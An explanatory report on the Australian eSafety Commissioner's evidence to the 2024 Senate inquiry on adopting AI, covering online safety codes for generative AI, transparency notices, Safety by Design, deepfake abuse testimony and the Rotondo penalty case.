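# The eSafety Commissioner's evidence to Australia's Senate inquiry on adopting AI, 2024

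## What evidence did the eSafety Commissioner give the committee?

Between March and November 2024, the Australian Senate's temporary Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquired into how Australia was taking up AI and what could go wrong. On the published record, the office of the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), the country's independent regulator for online safety, gave the committee one piece of evidence. This was its part of a letter from four regulators, which the committee published as submission 101. Neither Julie Inman Grant, who was Commissioner in 2024, nor anyone from her office appeared at the committee's hearings.

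Inman Grant spoke to senators about deepfakes in 2024, but she was addressing other committees, so those statements are not evidence to the AI committee, though they are easily mistaken for it. Deepfakes are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to depict a person realistically. eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement* comes from an inquiry into a bill on deepfake sexual material, and *Combatting misinformation and disinformation inquiry opening statement* comes from an inquiry into a different bill.

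### The committee

According to the Australian Senate's *Chapter 1*, the opening chapter of the final report, the Senate created the committee on 26 March 2024 and gave it until 19 September to report. It set seven terms of reference, the list of matters an inquiry has to consider:

- recent trends and opportunities in AI, particularly generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request)
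- risks and harms, "including bias, discrimination and error"
- how other countries were dealing with the risks
- uses of AI that could benefit citizens, the environment or the economy
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia
- threats from generative AI to democracy and trust in institutions
- the environmental effects of AI

eSafety's subject fits under risks and harms on the list, but only as one kind of harm among many. The list does not name online safety, children or sexual abuse. This may be part of why the regulator had such a small role in the inquiry, though the committee gave no reason in its documents.

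Six senators sat on the committee at any one time. The Australian Senate's *Members* page has Tony Sheldon, of the governing Labor Party, as chair and David Shoebridge, of the Greens, as deputy chair. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds came from the conservative opposition, the Coalition, and David Pocock was an independent. The remaining Labor seat was Fatima Payman's until 4 July and Lisa Darmanin's from that day. Another Labor senator, Varun Ghosh, took part without being a full member. (The full text of the final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), has Reynolds down as Labor. That is a misprint; she was a Liberal.)

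On 17 September, two days before the report was due, the Senate moved the deadline to 26 November because the committee wanted to see whether generative AI would affect the United States election on 5 November. In the meantime, the committee published an interim report on AI and elections. The final report misdates the interim report to 10 October 2023, more than five months before the committee existed. The year should be 2024, as on the title page of the Australian Senate's *Interim report* (2024). The day is also slightly uncertain. Dudley-Nicholson's story for the news agency AAP, republished as FBC News' *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* (2024), says the committee issued its recommendations "on Friday". The FBC News copy is dated 11 October, which was a Friday. The committee's own date, corrected to 10 October 2024, is probably the better one to use.

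The final report followed on 26 November 2024 (Copyright Agency, 2024).

### eSafety, its Act and the regulators' forum

Most of eSafety's powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021, a federal law. The Act lets eSafety investigate individual cases of cyberbullying of young people, serious online abuse of adults, and image-based abuse, which means sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of someone without consent.

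The rest concerns how online services run their systems. Under the Act, industry bodies first draft a code for their part of the online industry, covering two categories of content. Class 1 material is the most harmful, such as videos of child sexual abuse or terrorism. Class 2 material is less harmful and includes content that is only unsuitable for children, such as online pornography. eSafety registers the draft if it meets the Act's requirements, and can write a binding standard instead if it doesn't.

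The letter to the committee came from the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), whose members are eSafety, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (which covers broadcasting, telecommunications and some online content) and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator. By its own account, DP-REG dates from March 2022, when the four regulators formalised their existing cooperation. They use the forum to share information and work on problems that fall under more than one member's remit, but each keeps its own powers.

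In submission 101, DP-REG described some joint work and then gave each member its own section. Only the section under eSafety's name is eSafety's account of itself, and it mostly summarises what the office was already doing about AI.

### Submissions, hearings and questions on notice

A Senate committee receives evidence in three main ways, and some are more useful than others for working out what a regulator thinks.

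A submission is a document that a person or organisation sends to an inquiry. The Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings* page for another inquiry describes submissions as "opinions and proposals in writing". The sender chooses what to cover, emphasise and leave out, without being interrupted.

A hearing lets senators question witnesses and so choose much of what is discussed. A witness may begin with a prepared statement, but questions follow, and Hansard, the official transcript, records the answers. In the Australian Electoral Commission's *Opening Statement* (2024), from the first hearing, for example, the speaker was conscious of the committee's time and promised to be very brief.

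A witness who cannot answer a question at a hearing can take it on notice and reply in writing, often some weeks later. On 20 May, for example, Senator Pocock asked the Electoral Commission about the transparency of advertising on social media, and the committee had the answer on 11 June. Senators can also send written questions outside a hearing. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page has 59 answers for this inquiry, 48 to questions asked at a hearing and 11 to written questions.

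An organisation did not have to appear as a witness to receive written questions. Senator Sheldon sent some about audit standards to the Kingston AI Group, which is not listed among the witnesses under that name. The committee could have sent eSafety questions based on the joint submission alone, but there is no sign that it did.

### What the committee's lists contain

The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* has 245 numbered submissions. Number 101 is listed under "Digital Platform Regulator Forum" (DP-REG), and neither eSafety nor any of the other three members has a separate entry. Several organisations sent supplementary submissions later in the inquiry, but DP-REG did not.

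There is also no submission listed from the federal communications department, which was handling the public consultation on a review of the Online Safety Act at the time. The departments of home affairs, education, health, defence and industry all sent submissions, as did the Attorney-General's Department. The committee therefore received almost no direct evidence from the part of government responsible for online safety policy, and most of what it did receive was in eSafety's pages of the joint submission.

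The hearings tell the same story. The committee held six, and the Australian Senate's list of witnesses covers all of them:

- 20 May, Canberra: government scientists, the Electoral Commission, the Australian Human Rights Commission and university researchers
- 21 May, Sydney: the corporate regulator ASIC (the Australian Securities and Investments Commission), researchers, unions and industry groups
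- 16 July, Canberra: performers and other creative workers, lawyers, rights organisations and the software company Adobe
- 17 July, Canberra: mostly smaller technology companies, environmental and medical researchers, and health bodies
- 16 August, Canberra: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, two AI safety organisations and three government agencies
- 11 September, Canberra: Meta

Nobody appeared for eSafety, for DP-REG or for any other DP-REG member. The communications department sent no witness either.

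The committee was willing to hear from regulators. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, appeared with two colleagues and gave the committee four documents, three of them his own speeches or remarks. Tom Rogers, the Electoral Commissioner, appeared with his deputy, and Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, appeared on the same day. Each of the three bodies had also sent a submission in its own name.

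| Body | Submission | Witnesses at hearings | Answers on notice | Documents tabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Own (67) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Australian Electoral Commission | Own (60) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Australian Human Rights Commission | Own (71) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eSafety | Shared (101) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 59 answers on notice came from eSafety. Four have deepfakes in the title, so senators were clearly interested in the subject. They put those questions to Adobe, researchers at the Australian National University, the Attorney-General's Department, and two AI safety organisations that replied together, Good Ancestors Policy and Harmony Intelligence. Two of the four answers are about elections, whereas eSafety's main concern was sexual images and abuse.

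### How certain is the absence?

eSafety almost certainly did not testify at the hearings, since the witness list names individuals and covers every hearing date. Its absence from the submissions is slightly less certain. The committee attributed no separate submission to eSafety, but submission 245 is confidential and has no published author. (The final report's opening chapter counts all 245 submissions as public, which cannot be quite right.) Another nine are listed as "Name Withheld". These are more likely to be from private individuals, since a regulator would have little reason to hide its name on a submission about AI policy, but the list cannot prove that.

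eSafety's own records point the same way, with a catch. eSafety's *Submissions*, a page last updated in September 2025, has seven entries for 2024 and none is addressed to this committee. But the joint submission is missing from that page too, even though an earlier DP-REG submission on AI, from July 2023, is there. The page is evidently incomplete, so a missing entry is weak evidence taken alone. It is better evidence that eSafety was not avoiding parliamentary inquiries. Five of the seven entries went to parliamentary committees, four of them federal and one in Queensland, and in 2023 the office had made submissions to two inquiries specifically about AI, one in New South Wales and one on generative AI in schools.

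The witness list also doesn't show what the witnesses discussed. Senators may have asked other witnesses about eSafety's powers or record. Any such exchange would be in Hansard, but it would be evidence about eSafety from someone else.

It is unclear why nobody from the office appeared. The committee may never have asked, or eSafety may have thought the joint submission was enough, though DP-REG closed its letter by saying that it would "welcome further engagement".

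### When the regulators wrote

The joint submission is undated, but DP-REG most likely finished it in the first ten days of May 2024, if the regulators met the deadline. The letter mentions the government's 1 May announcement of a planned law against deepfake pornography, so DP-REG cannot have finished it before then. Submissions closed on 10 May, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate Committee recommends action on AI*. The latest possible date is 30 June, because DP-REG counted the submission among its work for the 2023–24 reporting year, which ended that day.

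If eSafety's letter was on time, it reached the committee before the first hearing and more than six months before the final report. That was too early to address the mandatory guardrails that the government proposed in September 2024, a set of ten duties for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI, which became central to the committee's recommendations. eSafety responded to that proposal in October, but it sent its response to the industry department. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply to the committee's reports on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the committee had finished, and listed eSafety among the 21 agencies that the industry department had consulted.

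## What did the joint submission say about generative AI and Safety by Design?

eSafety's part of the joint submission is a bulleted list that asks the committee for nothing. DP-REG gave the purpose of the letter as drawing attention to its "work to date", and the closest it came to a policy position was a reminder that in 2023 it had favoured using and strengthening existing laws.

Some of the items are small, such as a webinar on generative AI that eSafety had added to its teacher training, and staff watching for risks from new technology. Others describe its casework. eSafety wrote that its schemes covered synthetic child sexual abuse material, deepfake image-based abuse and AI-assisted bullying, that the public was starting to report AI-driven abuse, and that it had acted against one Australian adult. It gave no figures on how common any of this was. Towards the end of the letter, eSafety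 also mentioned the review of the Online Safety Act and the planned deepfake law.

Most of the rest is about rules for companies, and it depends on one legal claim.

### Why synthetic material counts as class 1

eSafety told the committee that the Act treats AI-generated class 1 material in the same way as real class 1 material. This follows from how the Act defines the category. As eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) on an earlier code explains, class 1 is material that Australia's classification scheme, which rates films, publications and games, has refused to classify or would refuse. What counts is the content of the image, so it makes no difference whether a camera or an AI model produced it.

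The claim seems right, but it only establishes the status of the image. The duties of the company behind the AI model depend on which of eight sections of the online industry it belongs to, because each section has its own code or standard. eSafety acknowledged that AI material also needed some rules of its own, and gave the committee two examples, one for search engines and one for a broad group of apps and websites. The case of a single synthetic child abuse image shows where these rules apply and where they don't.

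### If the image turns up in a search engine

If someone posts the image on a website and a search engine indexes the page, the search engine code applies. That code had been in force for about two months when the regulators wrote to the committee.

Industry associations drafted the search engine code. According to eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, the office delayed its decision on the draft in June 2023 because Microsoft and Google had announced that they would build generative AI into their search engines. Inman Grant called the draft "not fit for purpose", and eSafety gave the industry four weeks to revise it.

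The revised text, the *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2023), defines both "material" and "search results" to include anything AI generates. Search engines have to delist or block known child sexual abuse material and take steps to keep it out of AI-written answers and summaries. They have to test their algorithms regularly and use safeguards such as adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make a system produce something harmful. They have to review any feature that significantly increases the risk before adding it. They also have to research ways to help users spot deepfakes, and Information Age's *New search engine rules to tackle AI and child abuse* adds that they must make it clear when someone is using an AI feature.

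The first of two gaps is that the duty to delist covers only "known" material, which a recognised organisation has already verified and usually turned into a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise copies. Nobody has verified a newly generated image, so the duty does not apply to it yet, and the search engine has only its more general duties to test and improve its systems.

The other gap is that the code covers AI features only if they are part of a search engine, so it would not have applied if someone had made the image with a separate generator.

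### If the image comes from a separate AI tool

Standalone AI tools mostly count as "designated internet services" (DIS), the Act's catch-all category for websites and apps that aren't mainly for social media or messaging. eSafety told the committee that it had rejected the industry's own code for these services and drafted a standard with specific duties for generative AI.

eSafety rejected the code because the industry's draft did not require file storage services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive to detect known child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. eSafety had suggested adding this requirement, but the industry associations refused "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety replied that hash matching only compares fingerprints, without reviewing the files themselves, and that some large storage services were already using it. It also objected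 that a storage service could avoid enforcing its own rules by saying it could not review what users had stored. AI was not the reason for the rejection. eSafety mentions deepfakes only once in the main text of its reasons, as an emerging risk that future detection tools should be able to catch.

eSafety registered the final standard on 21 June 2024, six weeks after the committee's deadline for submissions. But it only took effect on 22 December, almost four weeks after the committee's final report. For the whole of the inquiry, then, no code or standard on class 1 material applied to a separate image generator. eSafety could act on the image under its complaints schemes, but it couldn't yet use the new standard against the company that ran the tool.

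eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) on the final version gives different duties to different parts of the AI supply chain:

| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI service without sufficient controls against making pornography or material refused classification | Prevent the generation of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material; test models regularly; check training data, prompts and outputs for child sexual abuse material; make AI outputs distinguishable |
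| Platform where users upload AI models for others | Ban misuse in the terms of use; act on breaches; give users a way to report problems |
| Supplier of pre-trained models to businesses | Answer eSafety's requests for risk assessments; report changes that increase the risk; keep records |
| File and photo storage | Detect and remove known child sexual abuse material and, in narrower circumstances, known pro-terror material |

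The first row covers only services "without sufficient controls". A "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, falls into that row if it lacks effective controls. A mainstream chatbot probably doesn't, even if its filters fail once, because a service is outside the category when its controls make such output unlikely. This gives companies a good reason to build the controls, but it also means that each company makes the first judgement about whether its own controls are good enough.

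eSafety had made the standard lighter in other places after consulting on the draft. A second eSafety *Fact sheet* (2024), on the changes, explains that it cut the duties of developers who supply models to other businesses while the market was developing and the government was considering broader AI rules. Platforms that share models no longer had to assess which safety features they could design into their services, because some respondents had called such duties disproportionate and infeasible. So the companies furthest from the finished image have the fewest duties, although a single model can end up in many different apps.

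### The argument about scanning

The loudest objection to the standards was about privacy and had little to do with generative AI. Electronic Frontiers Australia warned in *What are the RES DIS codes and why do they matter* that the planned standards would make companies scan emails, online photos and cloud storage for illegal content. RES stands for "relevant electronic services", which have their own standard and include email, messaging, dating sites and online games. The industry body Communications Alliance also responded to the drafts in its *Submission to the Office of the eSafety Commissioner* (2024).

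eSafety answered by adding exceptions. A provider of designated internet services does not have to use a detection tool if this would create a systemic weakness in the service, and a provider with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the provider from reading users' files, does not have to build a way around it. A tool must also be "reasonably practicable". Cost can count against it, but the provider has to weigh the cost against the severity of the harm. Anyone who relies on an exception has to take some other appropriate action instead.

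This addresses the worry about encryption better than the worry about scanning. A storage company that can read its users' files still has to check them for known abuse material, which the digital rights group objected to. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on whether comparing fingerprints counts as looking through someone's files. eSafety thinks it doesn't, but its critics aren't convinced.

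### What eSafety has done with the standard

eSafety first enforced the AI duties in September 2025, when it sent a formal warning to a British company behind two of the world's most visited "nudify" websites. People had used the company's services to make sexual images of Australian school children. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) classes the services as high-impact generative AI, the group in the first row of the table.

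Two months later eSafety announced that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, had rewritten its terms of use after the regulator raised concerns about whether it was complying with the lighter duties that apply to model platforms. eSafety said the company now had to enforce the new terms whenever it learned of a breach, and faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it failed to comply.

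The results are mixed. According to eSafety, its action in late 2025 led three widely used nudify services to withdraw from Australia, but they have since relaunched under a new owner, apparently with some changes. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, a list that runs to 6 November 2026, has only seven entries, at least three of which concern generative AI.

Two of those three, from May and June 2026, are for breaches of a newer code. The committee's letter was mainly about the most harmful material, but eSafety has since registered a second set of industry codes on content unsuitable for children, such as pornography and material about self-harm. These codes cover AI chatbots as well as image generators, so an AI companion that can hold sexual conversations has to check that its users are adults. Both 2026 breaches involved missing age checks.

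The newer codes have drawn more criticism. Digital Rights Watch's *The 'Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code' Explainer* (2026) argues that the new search code, in force since 27 December 2025, will increase the harm that Australians face online. eSafety defends the codes by citing a survey in which 26% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen sexual images or videos online. The survey is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that age checks in search engines will reduce it.

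### Expectations and transparency notices

eSafety next described the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which, unlike the codes and standards, are not binding. The communications minister sets these expectations, which list reasonable steps that online services should take to keep Australians safe. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) says that services don't have to comply, but eSafety can make a company report on what it is doing and can publish its conclusions. The publicity is meant to push companies to improve.

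eSafety makes companies report by sending them a transparency notice, and a company that ignores one can face a penalty. By the time of the letter the office had sent 19 notices covering 30 services. It had asked how companies used AI to protect people, for instance to detect grooming, and about risks from recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user next.

The joint submission says eSafety sent notices about generative AI, terrorism and child sexual abuse in February 2024, but the date seems to be wrong. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), eSafety's summary of the answers, says the office sent the notices on 18 March to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X. The questions covered the period up to 29 February, which may explain the mistake.

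The answers about Google's AI system Gemini are the most informative. Google scanned the images that users uploaded to Gemini for known child abuse material but not for known terrorist material, although it was already checking for terrorist material on YouTube and Google Drive. It also checked users' text prompts for child abuse but not for terrorism. Since Google already had a way of matching terrorist images, this looks more like a choice than a technical limit.

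The published numbers are less useful, because we can learn little from them about how much harmful material Gemini had produced. Google said it had received 86 user reports of suspected AI-generated child abuse material from Gemini, and eSafety also published a figure of 258 reports of suspected terrorist material. Google later asked for a correction. eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) explains that the 258 reports fell under Gemini's policy on "Dangerous Content", which covers much more than terrorism. Google also couldn't say how many reports in either group were accurate.

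Some companies answered late or not at all. Telegram sent information five months after the deadline and received an infringement notice. X challenged its notice before a tribunal, so eSafety had no answers about X's AI system, Grok, when it published the results. Meta had to answer only a few questions about its assistant, which it had not yet launched in Australia.

The committee couldn't use these results because eSafety published them on 6 March 2025, more than three months after the committee had finished. Google had replied on 22 May 2024, two days after the first hearing. The joint submission had said only that the results would be published "in due course".

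eSafety has since made some of its reporting more regular. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* records that in July 2024 it told eight providers, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to report every six months on child sexual exploitation. The Expectations changed too. The letter had mentioned a government proposal to add generative AI to them, and by June 2024 they included an expectation that companies consider users' safety when designing and running it.

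With a notice, eSafety can still only collect what a company says about itself, and Inman Grant seems to have come to see this as a serious weakness. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she argued in November 2026 that company policies and assurances were not enough to show whether safeguards worked, and that regulators should be able to examine the systems independently.

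### Safety by Design

The joint submission devotes one sentence to Safety by Design, eSafety's approach of asking companies to build in protections before anyone gets hurt. The sentence refers the committee to eSafety's August 2023 position statement on generative AI, which offers measures that companies "can adopt immediately".

Safety by Design has three principles, which predate the boom in generative AI. Companies are responsible for making their services safe, so the burden should not fall on users alone. Users should have the tools and settings to protect themselves. Companies should also be open about their safety work and accountable for the results.

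The position statement applies these principles to AI. Some of the harms it covers were already happening. In eSafety's announcement of the statement, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, Inman Grant said that the office had received its first reports that month of sexually explicit content generated by students. Investigators were also receiving reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deepfakes. The statement also covers future risks, such as automated grooming.

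Its measures cover each stage of a model's life. Developers should get informed consent from the people whose data they collect. Before release, they should have testers attack the model to see what harmful material it will produce (red-teaming). Once the model is in use, people need a quick way to report abuse, with a route to the police or support services in serious cases. Outside auditors should also check the safeguards. eSafety (2024) described much the same approach in its October response on mandatory guardrails, which called for assessing threats early, designing systems to prevent misuse, and continuing to watch for harms that nobody had predicted.

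All of this is advice that a company can ignore. The joint submission doesn't say so, which makes the sentence sound a little more reassuring than it should. But parts of the advice have since become law. The search code's "safety by design assessments" measure requires a search engine to review a risky new feature before releasing it. The standard for apps and websites requires some AI services to check their training data and test their models. For model-sharing platforms, however, eSafety removed the draft's duty to assess safety features, probably the closest thing to Safety by Design in their part of the draft.

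The review of the Online Safety Act that eSafety had mentioned to the committee led to a broader duty. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm, with fines that could reach billions of dollars. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that services will have to assess their risks in writing every year. The law also covers AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. An amendment by the independent MP Kate Chaney requires services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, though Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots.

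## What did Inman Grant tell other inquiries about deepfake abuse?

eSafety's letter to the AI committee gave deepfake abuse only a few lines, including a mention of action against one Australian adult. Inman Grant said much more to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, which was examining a bill to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. She appeared before this committee (the bill committee, for short) on 23 July 2024, six days after the AI committee's fourth hearing.

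According to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to its report, the Senate referred the bill to the committee on 27 June and asked it to report by 8 August. The committee published 35 submissions, including one from eSafety.

### The harms

Inman Grant told senators that deepfake abuse was becoming more common, was "very gendered" and caused great distress. She described research on image-based abuse in general, in which victims reported damage to their mental health and careers, and some had withdrawn from other people. Other witnesses said much the same about deepfakes. The law professor Rebecca Delfino describes victims who had panic attacks or were afraid to leave home in the Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, the main chapter of the bill committee's report.

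Inman Grant also raised synthetic child sexual abuse material, although other parts of the criminal law already covered it. She was worried partly because people can make new images with AI faster than analysts can verify and hash them. She said the extra material was already overwhelming investigators, whose time should go to finding real children. Tools for detecting deepfakes were also well behind the tools for making them.

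### Where the statistics come from

Inman Grant said in her statement that explicit deepfakes had increased "as much as 550 per cent year on year since 2019". This can't be right as an annual rate, because growth of 550% every year would have meant almost 1,800 times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in 2019.

She didn't name a source, but the figure matches one in *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by the consumer security website Home Security Heroes. It counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023, 550% more than in 2019. The 550% growth was therefore almost certainly over four years rather than one, or about 60% a year. The bill committee quoted it as annual growth in its report and added emphasis.

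Her other two headline figures appear to come from the same website. She said pornographic videos made up 98% of deepfake material online, and that 99% of this imagery was of women and girls. The website's 98% was a share of deepfake videos, so it doesn't cover still images, which many "nudify" apps produce. Its 99% was the share of people targeted in deepfake pornography who were women. The Parliament of Australia also cites an estimate from the company Sensity AI that 90–95% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography. The exact shares are uncertain, but the sources agree that most deepfakes are sexual and that nearly all the victims are women.

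Inman Grant named her sources for two other figures. She cited the research firm Graphika's finding that links to non-consensual deepfake pornography sites had increased by 2,408% across Reddit and X in 2023. She also cited the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, which found that only five of an estimated 15,000 AI companies in the United States had reported any AI-generated material to it. Most of those companies presumably don't run image generators, so this comparison is weaker than it sounds. Social media platforms had made 70% of the reports, which is more telling because it means that the material mostly came to light after someone had shared it.

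### The case for acting against apps

The bill targeted people who share sexual images. Inman Grant supported it, but she spent much of her time on the companies that make the images possible. She read out the advertising for two nudify apps, including the line "nudify any girl with the power of AI", and said it was hard to think of an innocent purpose for the apps.

Inman Grant argued that apps for making deepfakes cost the user almost nothing, while the damage to the person pictured can last for years. eSafety said thousands of these apps were available, often free and usable by anyone with a smartphone. She cited an investigation by the research group Bellingcat that found many of them belonged to a network under one holding company, set up in a way that hid their main purpose and helped them avoid enforcement. Punishing individual users would do little about a business like that.

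She had little faith in the app stores either. Apple bans pornographic apps, but she told senators that when its representatives visited eSafety a couple of months earlier, her staff found porn in front of them. In her experience, companies acted when their reputation or revenue was at stake, and many American ones would not act "unless it is strictly illegal".

Google told the same inquiry that it prohibits apps containing non-consensual deepfake sexual content and reviews apps before they reach its store. This is compatible with eSafety's account, since a company can enforce a good policy badly, but eSafety had only examples of poor enforcement, not a measure of how often it happened.

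### What she asked for

Inman Grant wanted the government to use the review of the Online Safety Act to consider new tools against apps whose only purpose is abuse. She said she would welcome the power to take down apps that exist mainly to nudify women or to create synthetic child abuse material.

Her office also asked for a public education campaign and for training to help police and courts deal with traumatised victims. It pointed out that the bill did not cover threats to share an image. Sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to publish an intimate image unless the victim pays or meets another demand, was the most reported form of image-based abuse.

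eSafety (2024) had given some of the numbers behind this a month earlier, in a submission of 21 June to the Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society. Sexual extortion made up 59% of reports to the image-based abuse scheme between July 2023 and March 2024, and most of those reports concerned boys and young men. The typical victim in eSafety's caseload therefore probably differed from the typical deepfake victim.

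The June submission has little on generative AI. eSafety repeated that its schemes covered AI-generated material, and warned that generative AI could be "weaponised against children and young people". It gave totals for the whole image-based abuse scheme, but no separate count of deepfake complaints. The scheme received 18,489 reports between January 2022 and June 2024. eSafety requested the removal of images from 9,495 web locations, and 89% of those requests succeeded.

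eSafety also admitted a limit on its power over illegal and restricted content that helps to explain what Inman Grant asked for in July. It could have a particular page, image or video removed, but not a whole website.

### How the civil scheme works: the Rotondo case

The Online Safety Act bans posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image of someone without their consent if either person ordinarily lives in Australia. The ban covers deepfakes because an image counts even if it only "appears to depict" the person. That person, or someone they authorise, can complain to eSafety. eSafety usually asks the website informally to remove the image, and told the bill committee that this had worked in more than 80% of cases. If it doesn't work, eSafety can order the person who posted the image to take all reasonable steps to remove it, normally within 24 hours. It can also ask the Federal Court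 for a penalty.

The first person to face a civil penalty case under the Act, by the Commissioner's account, was Anthony Rotondo. Justice Longbottom (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, set out what happened:

- **November 2022 to March 2023:** Rotondo posted six deepfakes on a website that specialised in them. He had found pictures of women online and uploaded them to a page that generated nude versions.
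- **5 May 2023:** After complaints, eSafety sent him a removal notice covering two of the images, and a direction to delete them and post no more of the two people shown. He replied that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me".
- **7 to 27 May:** He posted six more, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. eSafety fined him A$3,300 for ignoring the notice and the same for ignoring the direction, and he didn't pay.
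- **October 2023:** He came to Australia on holiday, and eSafety started court proceedings on 19 October. Queensland police arrested him eight days later over separate matters.
- **November 2023:** He gave eSafety his login details, and investigators took the images down.
- **26 September 2025:** The court ordered him to pay A$343,500 plus costs.

In December 2023, in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)*, Justice Derrington (2023) dealt with Rotondo for contempt because he had disobeyed court orders to remove material and stop posting it.

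The case against Rotondo is very probably the one eSafety meant in its letter to the AI committee. It had begun about seven months before the letter, and Inman Grant told the bill committee about a recent "ground-breaking" Federal Court case against one individual. The only detail that fits poorly is that Rotondo said he did not live in Australia, whereas the letter refers to an Australian adult.

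Longbottom ordered him to pay A$15,000 for each of the first five images and A$18,500 for the sixth, but A$35,000 for each of the six he posted after the notice, because by then he was deliberately defying the law. He also had to pay A$20,000 for ignoring the notice and another A$20,000 for ignoring the direction. eSafety had asked for between A$400,000 and A$450,000 in total.

For the victims, the case is less encouraging. One of the women had told eSafety that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency", although the video of her was clearly fake. The first two images stayed online for almost a year, and the judge accepted that they would probably never have come down without Rotondo's help. Rotondo told the court he had no money. He offered no evidence of this, though the judge accepted that he was not well off. The Australian Federal Police Association had warned the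 bill committee that a large fine does little to deter someone who can't pay it.

### How the new crime differs

Inman Grant described the civil scheme as a way of repairing harm, with the criminal law available for the worst cases. She said many victims just want the image taken down and do not want to go through a prosecution.

| | Civil scheme | Criminal offence in the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
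| Who brings the case | eSafety | Police and prosecutors |
| Standard of proof | Balance of probabilities | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Threats to share | Covered | Not covered |
| Maximum penalty | A$137,500 per breach in early 2023 | Six years in prison, or seven if aggravated |
| Main aim | Removal and deterrence | Punishment and deterrence |

Sharing private sexual material was already a federal crime, but only if the person shown could have expected privacy. Prosecutors told the bill committee that this condition often excluded deepfakes. If someone puts a woman's face on a publicly available pornographic video, neither the face nor the video was private. The new offence depends on consent instead. The offender must know that the person did not consent, or be reckless about whether they did, which includes not thinking about it.

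Most witnesses supported the bill, and the Coalition's Paul Fletcher had already backed its intention in his *Second Reading Speech* (2024). The most common objection was that the bill went too far in some places and not far enough in others.

Several witnesses wanted it to be a crime to create a sexual deepfake, even if the creator never shares it. Under the bill, creating the image only makes the offence of sharing it more serious. The Attorney-General's Department replied that the federal government has limited constitutional power over creation alone, which is usually a matter for the states. Some lawyers who gave evidence thought the federal government could get around this limit, for instance because making an AI image normally involves using the internet. On threats, prosecutors pointed to an existing offence of using a phone or internet service to menace or harass someone, but it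 doesn't cover threats made in person.

Victims' groups also disputed the bill's threshold for repeat offenders. The bill set a higher penalty for someone who already had three civil penalty orders against them, and the groups thought one should be enough. Inman Grant's evidence helped their case. She said that, as far as she knew, nobody her office dealt with had offended more than three times, and her office expected the provision to apply only rarely. If Rotondo's was the first penalty case, nobody had received even one such order under the Act when she spoke. The department said three orders showed persistent behaviour, and noted that the existing law used the same number.

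The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, had the opposite concern, that six or seven years in prison could be disproportionate when comparable state offences carried about three. It also worried that children as young as 10 could be prosecuted for sharing an image of an adult, and wanted the Director of Public Prosecutions to approve any case against a child under 16. The federal police answered that they had never charged anyone under 18 under the existing law and would use their discretion. This is some reassurance, but it depends on the police continuing this practice.

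The bill committee recommended that the Senate pass the bill urgently. It also recommended reviewing the three-order threshold after two years and working more with the states on creation and threats. *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr* expresses regret that the committee did not have more time. According to the *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*, the law came into force on 3 September 2024, nearly three months before the AI committee's final report.

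### Nudify services in late 2026

The 2024 law did not address the apps themselves, so eSafety has mostly used its industry standard against them, starting with the formal warning of September 2025. By October 2026, eight of the most widely used services had either left Australia or added age checks and stricter rules, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). The eight include services that are still available, and some of the withdrawals did not last.

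The story appeared as Inman Grant was about to give evidence to a new federal inquiry into AI, separate from the 2024 committee. eSafety told the new inquiry that its powers over non-sexual deepfakes, such as a humiliating face swap or fake dance video, were still limited. It can only seek their removal if they are serious enough to count as abuse under one of its schemes. eSafety had also helped set up a reporting system for schools, because more teenage boys were making sexual deepfakes of girls from publicly available photos.

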